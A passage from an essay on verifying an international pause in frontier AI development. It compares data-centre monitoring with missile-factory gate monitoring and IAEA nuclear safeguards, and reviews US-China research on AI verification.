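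The American monitors had no right to enter the workshops, and the Soviet monitors at Magna also stayed outside while Hercules continued to make motors for other American missiles. Each side therefore learned with considerable confidence whether a banned missile had left by the gate, but little else. Such an arrangement is attractive for a pause because most of a data centre's permitted work could remain secret.

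Even this modest arrangement led to a confrontation in March 1990, when the two sides were still arguing about how CargoScan should operate and the Soviet plant sent out several missiles without letting the Americans X-ray them. The monitors could protest and report the departure to Washington, but they couldn't stop the missiles. The two governments then agreed on procedures, and monitoring continued. Gate monitors at an AI site in the owner's country would also be unable to stop a shipment, but monitors at a site in a host country could call on the local police.

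The gate was useful because a missile is no threat while it stays in the factory, and because it can leave only on something like a railway wagon. But the owner of a trained model can use it where it is or send it out through a cable. The AI equivalent of CargoScan would be a tap on the data links, and it would still miss a finished model that stayed in the building.

Gate monitoring suits hardware better. A server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips weighs about 130 kg, so monitors would have a fair chance of noticing an attempt to move thousands of them. A single chip or a storage drive would be much easier to miss. Monitoring at Votkinsk also continued after the INF Treaty's right to monitor ran out in 2001, because the START treaty allowed the Americans to stay until December 2009.

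### A year of IAEA inspections

The IAEA's inspections show how much ground a well-established inspectorate can cover. In 2025 it applied safeguards in 190 states and made nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other places, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian report on the agency's latest safeguards statement. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), which puts the number of states at 191, adds the equipment figures:

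| IAEA safeguards work | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Field verifications | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Seals verified | 26,000 | more than 24,000 |
| Surveillance cameras maintained | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Commercial satellite images acquired | 1,768 | more than 2,800 |

The 2023 column comes from the IAEA's summary for that year, which also reports 14,302 days in the field. If each day counts as one eight-hour shift, that would be enough to keep one inspector on duty around the clock at 13 places. A pause agreement that required constant coverage by one inspector at each of twelve large data centres would therefore use nearly as much inspection time as the IAEA spends worldwide. It might need fewer specialists to support the inspectors. The IAEA had about 870 safeguards staff around 2022, of whom only about 275 were regularly deployed inspectors.

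Each facility gets about two visits a year on average, though some plants have frequent inspections and others hardly any. The IAEA can leave long gaps between visits because seals and cameras cover the time in between. A seal on a uranium container gives good evidence that the uranium is still inside, but a seal on a server shows only that nobody has opened it, not what the chips have been doing.

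The IAEA also bases its target detection times on how quickly someone could misuse the material. In a July 2025 letter, quoted in a report by the IAEA (2025), the agency reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium within a month. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235. By coincidence, one of the example's four sites would also need about a month to finish the run.

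That goal means little if the inspectors can't get in. American and Israeli forces had attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In February 2026, six months after the letter, Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA (2026). Under exchanged custody, a host's own meters would keep running without the inspectors. But Plan A also relies on the threat of destruction, and Iran's reply suggests that an attack, or perhaps just the threat of one, can end the cooperation that inspection depends on.

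The IAEA takes much longer to rule out hidden nuclear activity than misuse of declared material. It has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work, with 138 states. El Balad reported that for 2025 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of them. A statement published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, confirms that the IAEA was still working towards that conclusion for the other 63. For those states it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use, even though many of them have small nuclear programmes and no known interest in weapons. Argentina and Brazil didn't adopt the Additional Protocol in ABACC's first three decades, so the best-known case of mutual inspection never had to meet this higher standard.

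An AI inspectorate could compare largely independent sources, as the IAEA does. Krawec describes three: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, including the press and information from other governments. Split custody would provide two state reports on the same site, one from the host and one from the owner.

### American and Chinese researchers on AI verification

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on lessons from past cooperation and argues that verification could widen the range of AI risks on which the United States and China can work together. It was published on 24 November 2026 by the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that runs dialogues on AI safety between Chinese and Western scientists. The paper starts by turning broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check. For a pause, "we have stopped" would have to become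 something like "no job on these chips has exceeded this many operations since this date".

The paper discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, and treats them as complementary. The nuclear cases suggest why one approach wouldn't be enough. ABACC and Euratom provide oversight, if that means people with a right to look and ask questions. They can rely on it because their inspectors have nuclear material to weigh. At a data centre, the same inspectors would also need proof about the computation.

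Lawfare describes how such a proof could work. One country runs agreed code on its private data and shows the other the result, with evidence that it used the right code and data. The other country never sees the data. This could be very useful for confirming that a declared job was inference. But verifying a halt means checking everything the chips did, and valid proofs about permitted jobs don't rule out a job that the operator left off the list. Someone also has to account for all the chips and all their time, which depends on equipment in the building and probably on what the paper means by infrastructure.

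The mechanisms vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues expect that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing, and discussion with public authorities and companies. They present the paper as preparation for more capable AI that may need more ambitious measures, not as a plan for verifying a pause now. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) notes that the AI dialogue and incident channel the two governments announced in September have no verification or enforcement mechanisms.

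The paper also considers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. This may be a more realistic first step than putting a cluster on a rival's border, but Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn that joint work can leak secrets and that a partner could build a backdoor into shared infrastructure (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). They still consider verification one of the more suitable subjects for cooperation, because both sides need to understand the equipment before either can rely on it.

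American and Chinese nuclear laboratories tried something similar in the 1990s, when their scientists worked together on protecting and accounting for nuclear material. In July 1998 they held a joint demonstration of safeguards equipment at an institute near Beijing. The following year a committee of the US House of Representatives published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American weapons designs. As relations between the two countries worsened, the exchanges stopped, even though the demonstration had used ordinary equipment and involved no weapons secrets.
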